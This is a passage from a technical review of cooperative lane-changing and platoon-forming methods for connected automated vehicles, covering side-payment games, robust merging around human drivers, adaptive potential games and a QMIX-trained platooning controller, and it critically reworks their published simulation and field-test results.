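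In this second case, the group rule allows the coalition because the total cost falls by 2,103, but the individual rule forbids it because V1's cost rises by 1,376 and the others do not compensate V1. Hang and colleagues' formal definition uses the Shapley value to allocate the coalition's cost, but their case study compares V1's own driving cost in the two situations. V2 and V3 together save 3,479, which is enough to cover V1's loss. If they could compensate V1, and if a unit of cost meant the same to all three, splitting the net saving evenly would leave each of them 701 better off.

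A second case study has five CAVs, with V1 and V4 on the ramp, V2 in the nearer main lane, and V3 and V5 in the far lane. When all five are moderate, they form a full coalition, and V2 slows down and moves into the far lane. When V3 and V5 are aggressive, they break away and don't let V2 in, so V2 can only brake and the ramp vehicles have to speed up. When V2 is conservative, it stays on its own and brakes early. The behaviour is plausible, but the starting positions are implausible because V1 and V4 travel at 20 metres per second with only 6 metres between their reference points, which leaves a gap of about a metre between 5-metre cars.

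All the vehicles in both studies are CAVs, and the only numerical comparison of coalitions is a table of costs for three of them. A 1% lower cost, measured as a weighted sum of safety, comfort and speed, cannot be converted into vehicles per hour, and there is no stream of following traffic in which to count vehicles.

### Paying for the gap

*Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) adds the missing compensation. In its game, car A wants to move into the gap in front of car B. Each car calculates how much further it would travel if it got the space, then divides that distance by the speed it will eventually settle at to get the time saved. It multiplies the time saved by its value of time, the amount its occupants would pay to save an hour, to get its gain. The car with the larger gain gets the space and pays the other car half of that gain.

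In the paper's worked example, A would cover an extra 19.4 metres by changing lanes, which saves 2.26 seconds at a settled speed of 31 km/h. At \$10 an hour, this is worth \$0.0062. B would save 0.34 seconds by refusing, which is worth \$0.0023 at \$25 an hour. B's time is worth more per hour, but A would save much more time, so A changes lanes and pays B \$0.0031.

B ends up better off here, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. If refusing had been worth \$0.0050 to B, A would still have won the space and paid \$0.0031, leaving B \$0.0019 worse off than if it had kept its place. The even split follows from Lin and colleagues' assumption that, without an agreement, both cars would insist and suffer equally in the collision. On a real road, the car already in the lane normally has priority. If B could keep its \$0.0023 without an agreement, an even split of the remaining gain would raise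 the payment to about \$0.0043.

When B gains more by refusing, however, B keeps the space and pays A half of its gain. A car could therefore earn money by requesting lane changes it doesn't want. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles might exploit the system and call for work on pricing.

They tested the scheme in a simulation of a two-lane road 20 kilometres long. They set the value of time at 25 dollars an hour for one vehicle in five and 10 dollars for the rest. They varied penetration, the share of vehicles willing to trade, up to 100%. If either car in a pair doesn't trade, the two bargain without money, which amounts to tossing a coin. The baseline is therefore already fairly cooperative, since the car behind gives way half the time.

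Both groups generally benefited, the hurried ones by saving time and the others by earning money. The benefit grew with penetration and was largest in heavy congestion, at around 120 vehicles per kilometre. It practically vanished below 5% penetration, in free-flowing traffic, and in traffic too dense for anyone to change lanes. When only 1% of vehicles had a high value of time, they could save at most about 38% of their travel time. Valuing an hour at more than 40 dollars saved them no more time, because they could not pay the car in front to move. Li and Lin (2021), in *Three-Player Cooperative Game With Side-Payments for Discretionary Lane Changes of Connected Vehicles*, extended the idea to three players and objected that most cooperative lane-change models assume selfless drivers.

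Credits could take the place of money. Heshami and Kattan (2024), in *Towards Self-Organizing connected and autonomous Vehicles*, let up to nine CAVs on a three-lane motorway form coalitions of different sizes and choose their lanes jointly. Vehicles ahead can also accelerate to lengthen a gap. A vehicle that gives something up can receive tradable credits, which it could also use in other traffic-management schemes. In simulation, the coalitions could improve traffic flow and travel time compared with non-cooperative lane choice. Credits that keep their value from one trip to the next would suit lane changes well, since the same car sometimes gives way and sometimes needs space.

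### Whether vehicles would report their preferences truthfully

When payments depend on the value of time each vehicle declares, vehicles may declare a false one. Lin and colleagues simulated hurried vehicles that claimed the low value and unhurried vehicles that claimed the high value. Both kinds of lie lowered the lying vehicle's total benefit, which became negative in dense traffic. The researchers conjecture that the scheme encourages honesty, but leave a proof to later work.

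Their own example gives reason for doubt. Suppose A declares 5 dollars an hour when its true value is 10. Its declared gain is then \$0.0031, still more than B's \$0.0023, so A still gets the space but pays only \$0.0016. A car benefits from understating its value whenever the declared value is still high enough to win. The simulated lies were much cruder, a jump between 10 and 25 dollars, and a hurried car that claimed the lower value must often have lost the space. A car that could estimate the other's gain would do better by understating its value only slightly.

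The same problem arises without money. In Hang and colleagues' game, vehicles declared aggressive don't have to let V2 in, and the rules don't stop a manufacturer from declaring every car aggressive.

### Keeping clear of an unpredictable human driver

A CAV that expects a human driver to brake may be wrong, since the driver has not agreed to do so. In *Cooperative Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic can be Robust*, Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras (2023) avoid relying on that prediction by choosing a different gap. In their scenario, CAV C wants to enter the fast lane, where CAV 1 is ahead of a human driver, H.

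C can move in between them. To do so, it has to predict how H will drive, using a formula in which H wants to hold a steady speed, avoid hard acceleration and stay clear of C. C calculates H's likely response to its planned path, then revises its path and CAV 1's, and repeats this for up to five rounds. If the three paths stop changing, they form an equilibrium, but only for a driver who behaves as the formula describes.

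C can instead enter ahead of CAV 1. The two CAVs then plan their movements together, and H only has to keep following CAV 1, as before. Whether H drives aggressively or timidly doesn't affect the plan. The remaining risk is the ordinary one that a driver fails to brake for the car in front.

The better choice depends on the distance between H and CAV 1. Li and colleagues added up the time, energy and speed costs of all three vehicles:

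| Initial distance from H to CAV 1 | Total cost, C enters ahead of H | Total cost, C enters ahead of CAV 1 | Time for C to enter ahead of CAV 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.37 | 3.99 | 5.3 s |
| 30 m | 4.37 | 4.35 | 5.9 s |
| 40 m | 4.37 | 4.69 | 6.4 s |
| 100 m | 4.37 | 6.46 | 9.1 s |

Entering ahead of H always takes 3.4 seconds. With these starting speeds, the robust option is better up to about 30 metres, and a wrong prediction would also be most dangerous when the gap is small. At larger distances, C does better to rely on the prediction.

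The threshold will not carry over directly to real roads. The simulations give every vehicle, including H, a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, a third of the 1.8 seconds that Li and colleagues cite as usual. With 1.8 seconds at 28 metres per second, the safe distances in front of and behind C would add up to more than 100 metres, so C could seldom fit in ahead of H. The robust option can also disturb H. In one sample run, CAV 1 slowed to let C in, and H had to brake.

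In the baseline simulation, with three human drivers, the lane change took 7.4 seconds and had a total cost of 22.4. Entering ahead of CAV 1 took 6.4 seconds and had a total cost of 3.9, while entering ahead of H took 2.9 seconds and had a total cost of 2.8. The effects of automation and cooperation on this cost reduction of more than 80% can't be separated, because no run has two automated vehicles that act independently.

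### Learning what human drivers will do

Lu and Fu (2024), in *Game-based Lane-changing Decision Model for Leading CAVs in Mixed Platoons*, cite a coalition-game model by M. Fu and colleagues (2023) for several autonomous vehicles in connected mixed traffic. Their own model uses a non-cooperative game with the human driver as the opponent, in which each CAV that will lead a group weighs time and safety before it changes lanes. In simulation, their model cut the lane-changing time of the leading CAVs by about 40% compared with their baseline model, and more than 97% of the planned groups formed.

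Two further methods deal with a junction without traffic lights, where vehicles compete for space as they do in a merge, but more of them are involved. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023) uses level-k reasoning. A level-0 driver plans as if other vehicles stood still, a level-1 driver plans around the path of a level-0 driver, and a level-2 driver plans around that of a level-1 driver. The method assigns a level to each stream of traffic, which sets the order in which the streams pass. Every tenth of a second it tries every possible assignment, predicts the resulting paths, and keeps the assignment that brings the vehicles closest to their destinations overall. It gives turning vehicles less priority than those going straight, in line with how drivers behaved in video recordings from Shanghai.

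The same recordings supplied three types of simulated human driver. One experiment used the Shanghai junction's mix of 13% aggressive, 41% normal and 46% conservative drivers. Replacing all the normal drivers with CAVs reduced total delay by 42.5% and raised the mean speed by 0.3 metres per second. Because the baseline is human traffic, these gains include any that automation would achieve without cooperation. Another comparison changed only the coordination rule. At 20%, 60% and 100% CAVs, the level-k method gave higher speeds and less delay than a rule that lets vehicles through in batches, in order of arrival.

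The type of human driver made a large difference. At 60% penetration, replacing half of the normal drivers with conservative ones raised the share of vehicles moving slower than 2.4 metres per second from 22% to 67%.

### The adaptive potential game

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic*, estimate each driver's preferences during the encounter. The basis is a potential game, in which a single function for the whole system rises whenever one player improves its own position. Suppose vehicle $i$'s utility has a part $s_i$ for its own progress and comfort and a part $g_{ij}$ for its safety with respect to each other vehicle $j$. The safety part is the difference between the times at which the two would reach the point where their paths cross. Counting every pair once gives

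$$u_i = s_i + \sum_{j\ne i} g_{ij}, \qquad S = \sum_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij} .$$

If only vehicle $i$ changes its action, $u_i$ and $S$ change by the same amount. So when the vehicles' actions maximise $S$, no vehicle can do better by changing its own action alone. But a set of actions can be stable in this sense without maximising $S$. When two cars approach a crossing, for example, "A goes first" and "B goes first" may both be stable, and a step-by-step search can stop at the worse one.

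The method then adds two sets of weights and repeats the following cycle:

1. It finds the joint actions that maximise the weighted $S$ over the next eight steps.
2. The CAVs carry out their part. The human drivers do as they like.
3. It compares what each human driver did with what it had predicted, and adjusts two numbers that describe how much that driver cares about progress and about conflicts.
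4. It recalculates each vehicle's Shapley value from its effect on $S$. A vehicle in the middle of the junction counts heavily, and one that is leaving counts for almost nothing.

Here the Shapley value sets priorities within the calculation rather than dividing a gain among the vehicles, as it did in the convoy games. The weights also weaken the guarantee, because each pair's safety term in the weighted $S$ combines both vehicles' weights. An action can therefore raise the system total and still lower the utility of the vehicle that takes it.

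Fang and colleagues ran 100 simulated encounters at each penetration, with about eight vehicles in each. An encounter succeeded if nobody collided and everyone cleared the junction within 40 seconds. They also switched off each update in turn:

| CAV share | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither update | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Preference update only | 89% | 90% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
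| Shapley update only | 90% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Both updates | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Averaged over all penetration rates, success rises from 89% with neither update to 96% with both. Small differences between single cells mean little. At 100% CAVs, success is two points lower without the update that estimates human drivers' preferences, even though there are no human drivers, so random variation of about that size is to be expected. The 14-point gain at 37.5% is much too large to be random variation.

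An ordinary cooperative-game method, which assumes that everyone will cooperate, had collisions in 9% to 18% of encounters when human drivers were present. The adaptive method had them in 1% at the two lowest CAV shares and in none at higher shares. Two of the other methods had slightly shorter delays at low CAV shares, but had collisions in 15% to 23% of encounters. No method had any collisions when all vehicles were CAVs, so the adaptive method's safety advantage comes entirely from how it handles human drivers.

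These simulations also assume that every vehicle within 80 metres, human-driven or not, transmits its exact position and speed. Human-driven cars today don't transmit this information, so the CAVs would have to estimate it with their sensors.

### A field test with virtual drivers

Fang and colleagues then tried the method at Tongji Small Town, a test site in China. Two or three real CAVs drove alongside simulated human-driven cars and received data about them as if they were real traffic. The controller updated its decisions ten times a second, and safety drivers could take over.

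For comparison, two CAVs first ran the decision software of an autonomous-driving start-up at a junction with one real human driver. All three vehicles accelerated towards the junction, braked abruptly after about 10 seconds and deadlocked. The human driver eventually went first. Both CAVs remained stopped until their safety drivers intervened, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

The test of the new method added three virtual human-driven cars. One kept accelerating even though the plan had another vehicle going first. The controller classified this driver as aggressive and slowed a CAV, and all the vehicles got through. The real human driver began to accelerate, noticed the approaching traffic a second later, and then followed the recommended speed.

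That recommendation complicates the comparison, because the second test changed both the software and the information available to the human driver, whose car had a communication unit and received advice. The second scene was harder, which favours the new method, but the published comparison describes only one run of each. It shows that the method can run in real time on real vehicles, but it doesn't measure how often either system deadlocks or report any throughput.

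Estimating preferences from behaviour removes the need for honest declarations, but it rewards drivers who push ahead. The simulated driver who ignored the plan went first. If human drivers learn that CAVs back down, more of them may drive that way. The simulation could not show this effect because its drivers could not learn.

### Computing time

A plan for a merge is useful only if it arrives before the vehicles have moved much. Hang and colleagues' optimiser took about 0.06 seconds per step for three vehicles and 0.07 for five. Their design runs the optimiser in the cloud, so sending messages there and back adds to the delay.

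Li and colleagues' joint plan for two CAVs took 204 milliseconds to compute numerically, and a car at 28 metres per second travels almost 6 metres in that time. They also derive an analytical solution, which should be faster. The option that predicts what the human driver will do requires solving three smaller problems per round, at about 50 milliseconds each. Five full rounds would take 0.75 seconds, in which the car would travel 21 metres.

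As with convoys, the number of possible groupings adds to the computation. Nine vehicles, the maximum in Heshami and Kattan's model, can be grouped in 21,147 ways. The usual remedy is to treat several vehicles as one. Hang and colleagues combine neighbours with the same driving style, and the adaptive potential game can combine vehicles with similar movements when computing power is short. Both methods save time by ignoring differences among the combined vehicles.

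### Delays for vehicles outside the coalition

A coalition that saves its members time can delay other cars. In Lin and colleagues' example, A saves 2.26 seconds and B loses 0.34. If six cars follow closely behind B and each also loses 0.34 seconds, the total loss in that lane is about 2.4 seconds, slightly more than A's gain. The cars that were behind A may gain from its departure, so the net effect could be positive or negative, but the payment does not depend on the effects on either group. Hang and colleagues likewise leave the interaction with upstream and downstream vehicles to future work.

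In Li and colleagues' results, the best place for C to enter can depend on whose costs the planner includes. Entering ahead of the human driver has a total cost of 4.37, of which 3.11 falls on the two CAVs and 1.26 on the human driver. Entering ahead of CAV 1 has a cost of at least 3.99 for the CAVs and none for the human driver. Two CAVs that minimised only their own costs would therefore cut in ahead of the human driver at every distance tested. They make the robust choice at short distances only because the planner also counts the human driver's cost. The group's earlier work optimised the lane change for the vehicle making it, which they say may reduce the road's throughput. Chavez Armijos (2024) discusses the difference between the two approaches at length in a dissertation, *From selfish to social optimal planning for cooperative autonomous vehicles*.

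Lin and colleagues measured the effect on vehicles that did not trade. When half of the vehicles traded, the mean speed of the others fell almost unnoticeably, while the average over all traffic rose slightly at intermediate densities. They also simulated a ring road, where stop-and-go waves looked somewhat milder with trading than without it at 13 vehicles per kilometre and lane, and much the same at 33. Vehicles with a high value of time travelled up to 60% faster than those with a low one. The payments mainly changed which vehicles got ahead. Mean speed at a given density barely changed, so the road carried about as many vehicles as before.

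## Changing lanes to build platoons

A lane change can raise a road's capacity if it puts one CAV directly behind another, because the follower can then keep the shorter gap that CACC allows. When few vehicles are CAVs, they rarely line up this way by chance, so a CAV has to look for a partner and change lanes to join it.

### From a radio message to a short gap

Not every CAV within the 300-metre message range is worth pursuing. In the 2026 simulation by Mu and colleagues, CAVs aim for 20 metres per second and human drivers for 18 to 22. A CAV in a clear lane therefore gains only about 2 metres per second on another stuck behind a slow driver, or 160 metres over an 80-second run.

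The CAV must also work out which vehicle sent a message. Commercial GPS receivers can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres, so the CAV may confuse a car straight ahead with one in the next lane. In their 2025 study of early deployment, Mu and colleagues have each CAV compare the positions and speeds it receives with its own sensor measurements, and accept a match only after 34 consecutive readings agree. In simulation, matching took 4.5 seconds on average. The CAVs never picked the wrong vehicle, but they mistook about 6% of connected leaders for unconnected ones.

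The delay is trivial for a CAV that keeps the same leader throughout the 20-minute simulation. It matters more for one that often changes leaders, since each change requires a new match. The 2026 simulation doesn't model this delay, although a single match would take almost 6% of its 80-second run.

In the 2025 method, a CAV considers changing lanes only when the vehicle ahead is unconnected and the leader in an adjacent lane is connected. It counts the connected vehicles in line there so that it can prefer a longer platoon. The method also applies MOBIL's safety and incentive tests. In the 2026 simulation, the lane change takes about 2.4 seconds. The CAV then switches from ACC to CACC and closes the gap to the leader. At 20 metres per second, cutting the time gap from 1.5 to 1.0 seconds requires it to gain 10 metres, which takes 10 seconds at a speed difference of 1 metre per second.

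### Simple rules and central plans

The simplest way to coordinate these moves is to have each CAV follow a greedy rule, taking the best immediate step without considering what the other CAVs might do. In the version Mu and colleagues use as a baseline, a CAV finds the nearest connected vehicle within its search range and determines which direction would bring it closer. It changes lanes only if MOBIL also selects that direction and the target lane is safe.

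That second condition makes the rule very restrictive. A lane change that would complete a platoon but bring no immediate gain in acceleration fails MOBIL's incentive test. A greedy rule that counted the platoon itself as a benefit would probably change lanes more often and might form more platoons, but the study doesn't include one.

One of its examples shows how a greedy choice can lead to a worse outcome. Three CAVs are in separate lanes, and those in lanes 2 and 3 are stuck behind slow human drivers. Under the greedy rule, the CAV in lane 2 moves behind the one in lane 1, which leaves the CAV in lane 3 alone. With the trained controller, the CAVs in lanes 1 and 3 both move to lane 2 and form a platoon of three. The slow driver in lane 2 then moves into the space left in lane 1, and all three CAVs reach their desired speed. This result depends partly on that driver's decision to move,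 which the CAVs don't control.

A central computer that plans for every car could avoid such mistakes, but it may not be necessary. In *Where to Decide?*, Heinovski and Dressler (2023) compared three ways of assigning cars to motorway platoons by desired speed and position. In the first, a central computer with data on every vehicle finds the best assignment by mixed-integer programming, an exact method for problems with yes-or-no choices. In the second, the central computer picks matches greedily. In the third, each car chooses greedily from the vehicles within radio range.

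The distributed greedy method did about as well as the exact one on most measures, and both beat the central greedy method. But the aim was to find platoons that suited individual cars, and matching a car's preferred speed may not make the best use of the road.

Central planning has a stronger case where the cars share a deadline. *A platoon formation algorithm for intersections with blue phase control* deals with junctions that have CAV-only lanes and a "blue phase", a signal phase reserved for CAVs. A traffic controller asks for platoons of particular sizes, and the 2024 algorithm chooses each CAV's lane, place in line and speed so as to minimise

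$$k_1\sum_k \Delta L_k + k_2\sum_{i,t} O_i(t) + k_3\sum_i \big(x_{\text{end}}-x_i(T)\big).$$

Here $\Delta L_k$ is the difference between the requested and actual size of platoon $k$, and $O_i(t)$ is 1 if vehicle $i$ changes lanes at time $t$. The last term is the distance remaining to the stop line at the end of the planning period, so it penalizes plans in which cars drive slowly. The weights $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ balance the three aims.

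The problem grows quickly with traffic, from 403 variables at 200 vehicles per hour to 5,386 at 1,200 in one configuration. On a laptop, the average solution took less than 9 seconds at flows below 800 vehicles per hour per lane. That is just fast enough, because a car at 10 metres per second takes 9 seconds to cross the 90-metre zone in which the controller detects it. The model assumes that the controller receives every CAV's position without delay and that human drivers leave the CAV lanes as soon as they enter the zone where platoons form.

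### A controller trained on a shared reward

Mu and colleagues' 2026 controller replaces both the fixed rule and the central plan with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to a high numerical reward. Once a second, each CAV chooses to move left, move right or stay. All CAVs receive the same reward:

$$r = 0.2\,r_v + 0.3\,r_c + 1.0\,r_s + 5.0\,r_o + 1.0\,r_t + 0.5\,r_\ell .$$

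- $r_v$ is the CAVs' average speed as a fraction of the desired speed, with no credit for exceeding it.
- $r_c$ is the share of CAVs in a platoon, and $r_s$ is the share that have been in one for at least 3 seconds.
- $r_o$ subtracts 1 for every collision.
- $r_t$ penalises a CAV that would hit the vehicle ahead within 2 seconds if neither changed speed.
- $r_\ell$ subtracts 1 for a lane change, or 1.5 if the CAV leaves a platoon, with an extra penalty for repeated changes. The total is divided by the number of CAVs.

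Suppose there are 12 CAVs, and one changes lanes to join another that was also alone. The lane change incurs a one-time penalty of 0.5 × 1/12, or about 0.04. The new pair raises $r_c$ by 2/12, which adds 0.05 to the reward at each decision. After 3 seconds, $r_s$ also rises by 2/12, which adds another 0.17. Almost any safe lane change that creates a lasting pair is therefore worth making under this reward.

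The reward differs from road capacity in two ways. Six CAVs in three pairs score as highly on platooning as six in a single platoon, although the pairs have three short gaps and the single platoon has five. The reward also excludes human drivers' speeds, so a CAV that makes a human driver brake receives no direct penalty unless they collide.

A shared reward makes it hard to tell which CAV's action helped. Mu and colleagues handle this with QMIX, a method that trains the vehicles together but lets each choose its own actions afterwards. Each CAV $i$ has a function $Q_i$ that estimates the future reward from each of its three actions, given what it can observe. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate for the whole group:

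$$Q_{\text{total}} = b_0 + \sum_j u_j\,\phi\Big(b_j + \sum_i m_{ji}\,Q_i\Big), \qquad u_j\ge 0,\quad m_{ji}\ge 0 .$$

Here $j$ numbers the network's internal units, and $\phi$ is a fixed, increasing function. The weights $u_j$ and $m_{ji}$ and the offsets $b_0$ and $b_j$ depend on the state of the traffic. The weights are never negative, so raising one vehicle's value can't lower the group's. If each CAV picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, their joint action has the highest $Q_{\text{total}}$. With 12 CAVs there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, combinations of actions, but each vehicle needs to compare only its own three values, which makes 36 in total.

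Training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between $Q_{\text{total}}$ and

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{total}}(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. In this way a lane change can earn credit for a platoon that forms several seconds later.

The rule that no weight may be negative causes problems when one CAV's best action depends on another's. Suppose two CAVs are in adjacent lanes with room to merge. If only one changes lanes, they form a platoon, but if both do, they swap lanes and stay apart. A single $Q_i$ can't rank moving above staying when the other CAV stays and below it when the other moves. Training can still settle on a convention, for example that the rear car moves. Each CAV's observations also include a flag for neighbours that are already changing lanes.

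Those observations come from a grid of 5-metre cells covering three lanes within the range of the CAV's sensors. A convolutional neural network scans the grid for local patterns. Because the grid has a fixed size, the same controller works for any number of vehicles. Radio messages add a summary of the connected traffic between 80 and 300 metres ahead.

Three filters check the chosen actions before any CAV carries them out:

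- A safety mask blocks a lane change unless the time to collision with vehicles in the target lane exceeds 2.5 seconds.
- An arbiter reserves a contested gap for one CAV, and the other must wait for the next decision.
- A "worth gate" cancels a lane change unless it brings the CAV next to a connected vehicle it can reach or gives it a meaningful gain in speed or space.

At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, 2.5 seconds corresponds to only 5 metres, so the mask permits some tight merges. The simulator uses a central arbiter, so a real version would need a roadside computer or an exchange of messages to reserve the gaps.

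### More platoons, little more capacity

Mu and colleagues trained the controller for 5,000 simulated runs in which autonomous vehicles made up 17%, 25% or 33% of traffic, then tested it at three other shares. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 runs with 24 vehicles on three lanes.

| Penetration | Method | Platoon rate | Longest platoon (vehicles) | Lane changes per CAV | Mean speed (m/s) | Capacity (vehicles per hour per lane) |
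|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | MOBIL | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 1,440 |
| 12.5% | Greedy rule | 0.28 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 18.5 | 1,454 |
| 12.5% | Trained controller | 0.35 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 1,457 |
| 37.5% | MOBIL | 0.52 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 1,654 |
| 37.5% | Greedy rule | 0.69 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 19.0 | 1,726 |
| 37.5% | Trained controller | 0.81 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 19.1 | 1,739 |
| 50% | MOBIL | 0.70 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 1,809 |
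| 50% | Greedy rule | 0.79 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 19.3 | 1,884 |
| 50% | Trained controller | 0.89 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 19.4 | 1,909 |

At 12.5% penetration, the trained controller's platoon rate is 25% higher than the greedy rule's (0.35 against 0.28), but its capacity is only 0.2% higher. With three CAVs on the road, the higher rate means that one extra pair exists about a tenth of the time. The pair shortens one of the 21 gaps by roughly 9 metres. Averaged over all the gaps and the whole run, the reduction is about 5 centimetres out of 46 metres, or 0.1%. The ceiling on grouping implies that no controller could do much better with so few CAVs.

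At 50% penetration, the trained controller produces 13% more platooning than the greedy rule and 1.3% more capacity. Its capacity is 5.5% higher than MOBIL's, but longer platoons may explain only about half of that gain. On average, the controller puts 2.3 more CAVs in platoons than MOBIL does. If the number of platoons stays about the same, this adds 2.3 short gaps and cuts the mean spacing by about 1.1 metres, whereas the published speeds and capacities imply a cut of about 2.2 metres.

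The starting positions may account for some of the rest. The vehicles begin with gaps of 40 to 60 metres, which corresponds to about 1,310 vehicles per hour for 5-metre cars at 20 metres per second. Capacity is calculated from speed and spacing on a road with no inflow or outflow, so it also depends on how far the vehicles have closed up within 80 seconds. A CAV that moves close behind another early in the run removes a long starting gap and also shortens the gap it would eventually have kept.

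The three methods also had different filters. The greedy rule used the safety mask and the arbiter but not the worth gate, and MOBIL used none of the three. This makes it hard to attribute the trained controller's lack of collisions to training, even though MOBIL had collisions in up to 2% of runs. The worth gate doesn't explain the higher platoon rate, because the trained controller still reached 0.88 at 50% penetration without it, though with 1.95 lane changes per CAV rather than 1.5.

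The mixing network mattered far less than the reward. A version that simply added up the $Q_i$ reached 1,907 vehicles per hour at 50% penetration. Another version, which kept the mixing network but replaced the grid with a list of the six nearest vehicles, reached 1,905. The full version learned faster, needing about 100 training runs to reach a given platoon rate, while the other two needed 400 and 900. Removing both platooning terms from the reward cut the platoon rate from 0.88 to 0.73, and the CAVs made about five lane changes each.

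Mu and colleagues also tested the controller with human drivers who were all up to 10% more aggressive or calmer. The platoon rate, mean speed and capacity changed by less than 5%. This was a mild test, since the time gaps of the simulated driver types already range from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds.

### Help from the cars in the target lane

*Platoon-aware cooperative lane-changing strategy for connected automated vehicles in mixed traffic flow* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain. A CAV looks for a platoon below its maximum size, and CAVs in the target lane adjust their speed to open a gap for the arriving vehicle. At 50% CAV penetration and moderate density, the strategy raises capacity by 450 vehicles per hour, or 10.1%.

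The baseline is discretionary lane changing, in which vehicles change lanes by choice, usually to gain speed or space, without coordinating. This resembles the MOBIL case above, so the closest comparison is 10.1% against 5.5%. The benefit was greatest in moderate to heavy traffic with a fairly even mix of CAVs and human drivers, which is consistent with the pair-counting argument.

The published percentage gain and the 450 extra vehicles imply a baseline of about 4,440 vehicles per hour. Jiang and colleagues call this lane capacity, but it would mean an average headway of 0.8 seconds in a lane where humans drive half the vehicles. The figure would be more plausible as the total for two or three lanes. The percentage could still be right, but the 450 extra vehicles shouldn't be read as a gain per lane.

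In their simulations, the strategy may also reduce the number of lane changes, because a CAV that has joined a platoon has a reason to stay, whereas an uncoordinated driver may keep changing lanes for small gains in speed. Mu and colleagues' trained controller, however, made more lane changes than MOBIL. Whether platoon-seeking disturbs traffic more or less than ordinary driving therefore depends on how often the baseline drivers change lanes.

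### Cooperating past an unconnected car

A CAV can sometimes get part of the benefit without changing lanes, by cooperating with a transmitting car two places ahead. Mu and colleagues tested this extension of CACC, called CACCu, in 2025. The "u" stands for the unconnected vehicle in between. CACCu predicts that vehicle's acceleration with a simple car-following formula and uses the prediction in place of the radio message that ordinary CACC would receive from the car directly ahead.

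The transmitting car can have a human driver, so the number of possible partners depends on the share of connected vehicles, $c$, rather than on the share of CAVs. In random order, a CAV can use ordinary CACC with probability $c$. CACCu adds the cases in which the first car ahead is unconnected and the second is connected:

$$c+(1-c)\,c .$$

With 10% connected vehicles, this gives 19% instead of 10%, close to the simulated 18.2% and 9.5%. With 60% connected vehicles, it gives 84% instead of 60%. The study's "24%" improvement is therefore a rise of 24 percentage points, about what would be expected from a random order of vehicles.

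Adding lane changes helped most when connected vehicles were rare. With 3% CAVs and another 3% connected human-driven cars, the CAVs spent about 35% of the time cooperating with a vehicle ahead, compared with less than 10% without lane changes. Only three of the 100 vehicles were CAVs, so the effect on traffic as a whole was small. The human drivers never changed lanes in this simulation, so they could not cut into the platoons.

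When up to about 60% of vehicles were connected, the extra lane changes had little effect on other traffic. Above that share, they began to cause disturbances that could cancel some of the gains. A CAV can then usually find a connected vehicle one or two places ahead in its own lane, so changing lanes helps less. The study didn't measure throughput.

### Spreading CAVs out, or splitting a platoon

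Some researchers want the CAVs spread among the human drivers instead of grouped in one block. In *Mixed Vehicle Platoon Forming*, Shi, Dong and colleagues aim for a six-vehicle platoon led by a CAV, with its three CAVs evenly spaced so that each can smooth the driving of the people behind it. This arrangement is good for stability and energy use, but it gives up the short gaps between neighbouring CAVs.

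The CAVs start in random lanes and have 600 metres to form the line. Across 1,000 simulated scenes, a controller trained by reinforcement learning got them into one line 85% of the time, against 87% for a fixed rule. It achieved the intended even spacing in only 11% of scenes, a 175% improvement on the rule's 4%.

Forming the platoon lowered the average speed of all vehicles in the 600-metre zone by 4.3% compared with uncoordinated driving. At 25 metres per second, that adds about a second to each vehicle's journey. Over the full 10 kilometres, the six platoon vehicles used about 10% less energy, and travel time fell by up to 2.7%, or roughly 11 seconds. The one-second delay is therefore worthwhile for a vehicle that stays in the platoon for the next nine kilometres. The other five to seven vehicles on the road are also delayed, and Shi and colleagues don't report whether those vehicles gain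 anything later.

Lu and Fu limit lane changes more directly in their game for CAVs that lead mixed platoons. They first assign the leaders to lanes in the way that requires the fewest changes, and revise the assignment only when the game's payoffs favour another lane.

A platoon may also have to split and form again. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Emergency Scenarios*, simulate three CAVs approaching a vehicle that is braking sharply. A trained controller decides how to divide the platoon. Each part then acts as a coalition, and its vehicles either stay in their lane or change lanes to maximise the sum of their payoffs for safety, speed and keeping together.

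In 100 simulations, collisions fell from 21% with a rule-based method for the individual vehicles to 1% with the coalition game. The platoon re-formed in 88% of cases, against 80% with the rules. Kong and colleagues then added an index of how difficult it would be for the last vehicle to get back to the first, given the traffic in between. With it, the platoon re-formed in 94% of cases and about a quarter sooner, but its average speed dropped from 26.1 to 24.9 metres per second. Regrouping quickly can thus mean giving up speed. (The paper gives the regrouping times in minutes, about 6.2 without the index and 4.6 with it, though seconds would fit the manoeuvres better.)

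### When to stay in lane

A lane change leaves an empty space in the old lane, which can reduce the road's capacity by more than the platoon increases it. In the running example at 20 metres per second, joining a platoon cuts the road a CAV takes up from 39.2 to 29.2 metres, but the CAV leaves 39.2 metres empty in its old lane. Until the next driver in that lane closes at least 29.2 metres of the space, the road as a whole carries less traffic than before.

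A driver going 2 metres per second faster than the traffic needs about 15 seconds and more than 300 metres to close the gap. If there is a busy bottleneck within that distance, the CAV should stay in its lane. The calculation assumes that the CAV changes lanes without making anybody brake, so the real distance may be longer. It may be shorter if another car moves into the gap.

An early start can also reduce the number of lane changes. In one test of the intersection algorithm, three vehicles had to change lanes when they had 100 metres to form platoons. With 50 metres, five vehicles made seven lane changes in total. When traffic is heavy, *A platoon formation algorithm for intersections with blue phase control* recommends asking no more than 70% of CAVs to join platoons, because the number of lane changes starts to rise beyond that.

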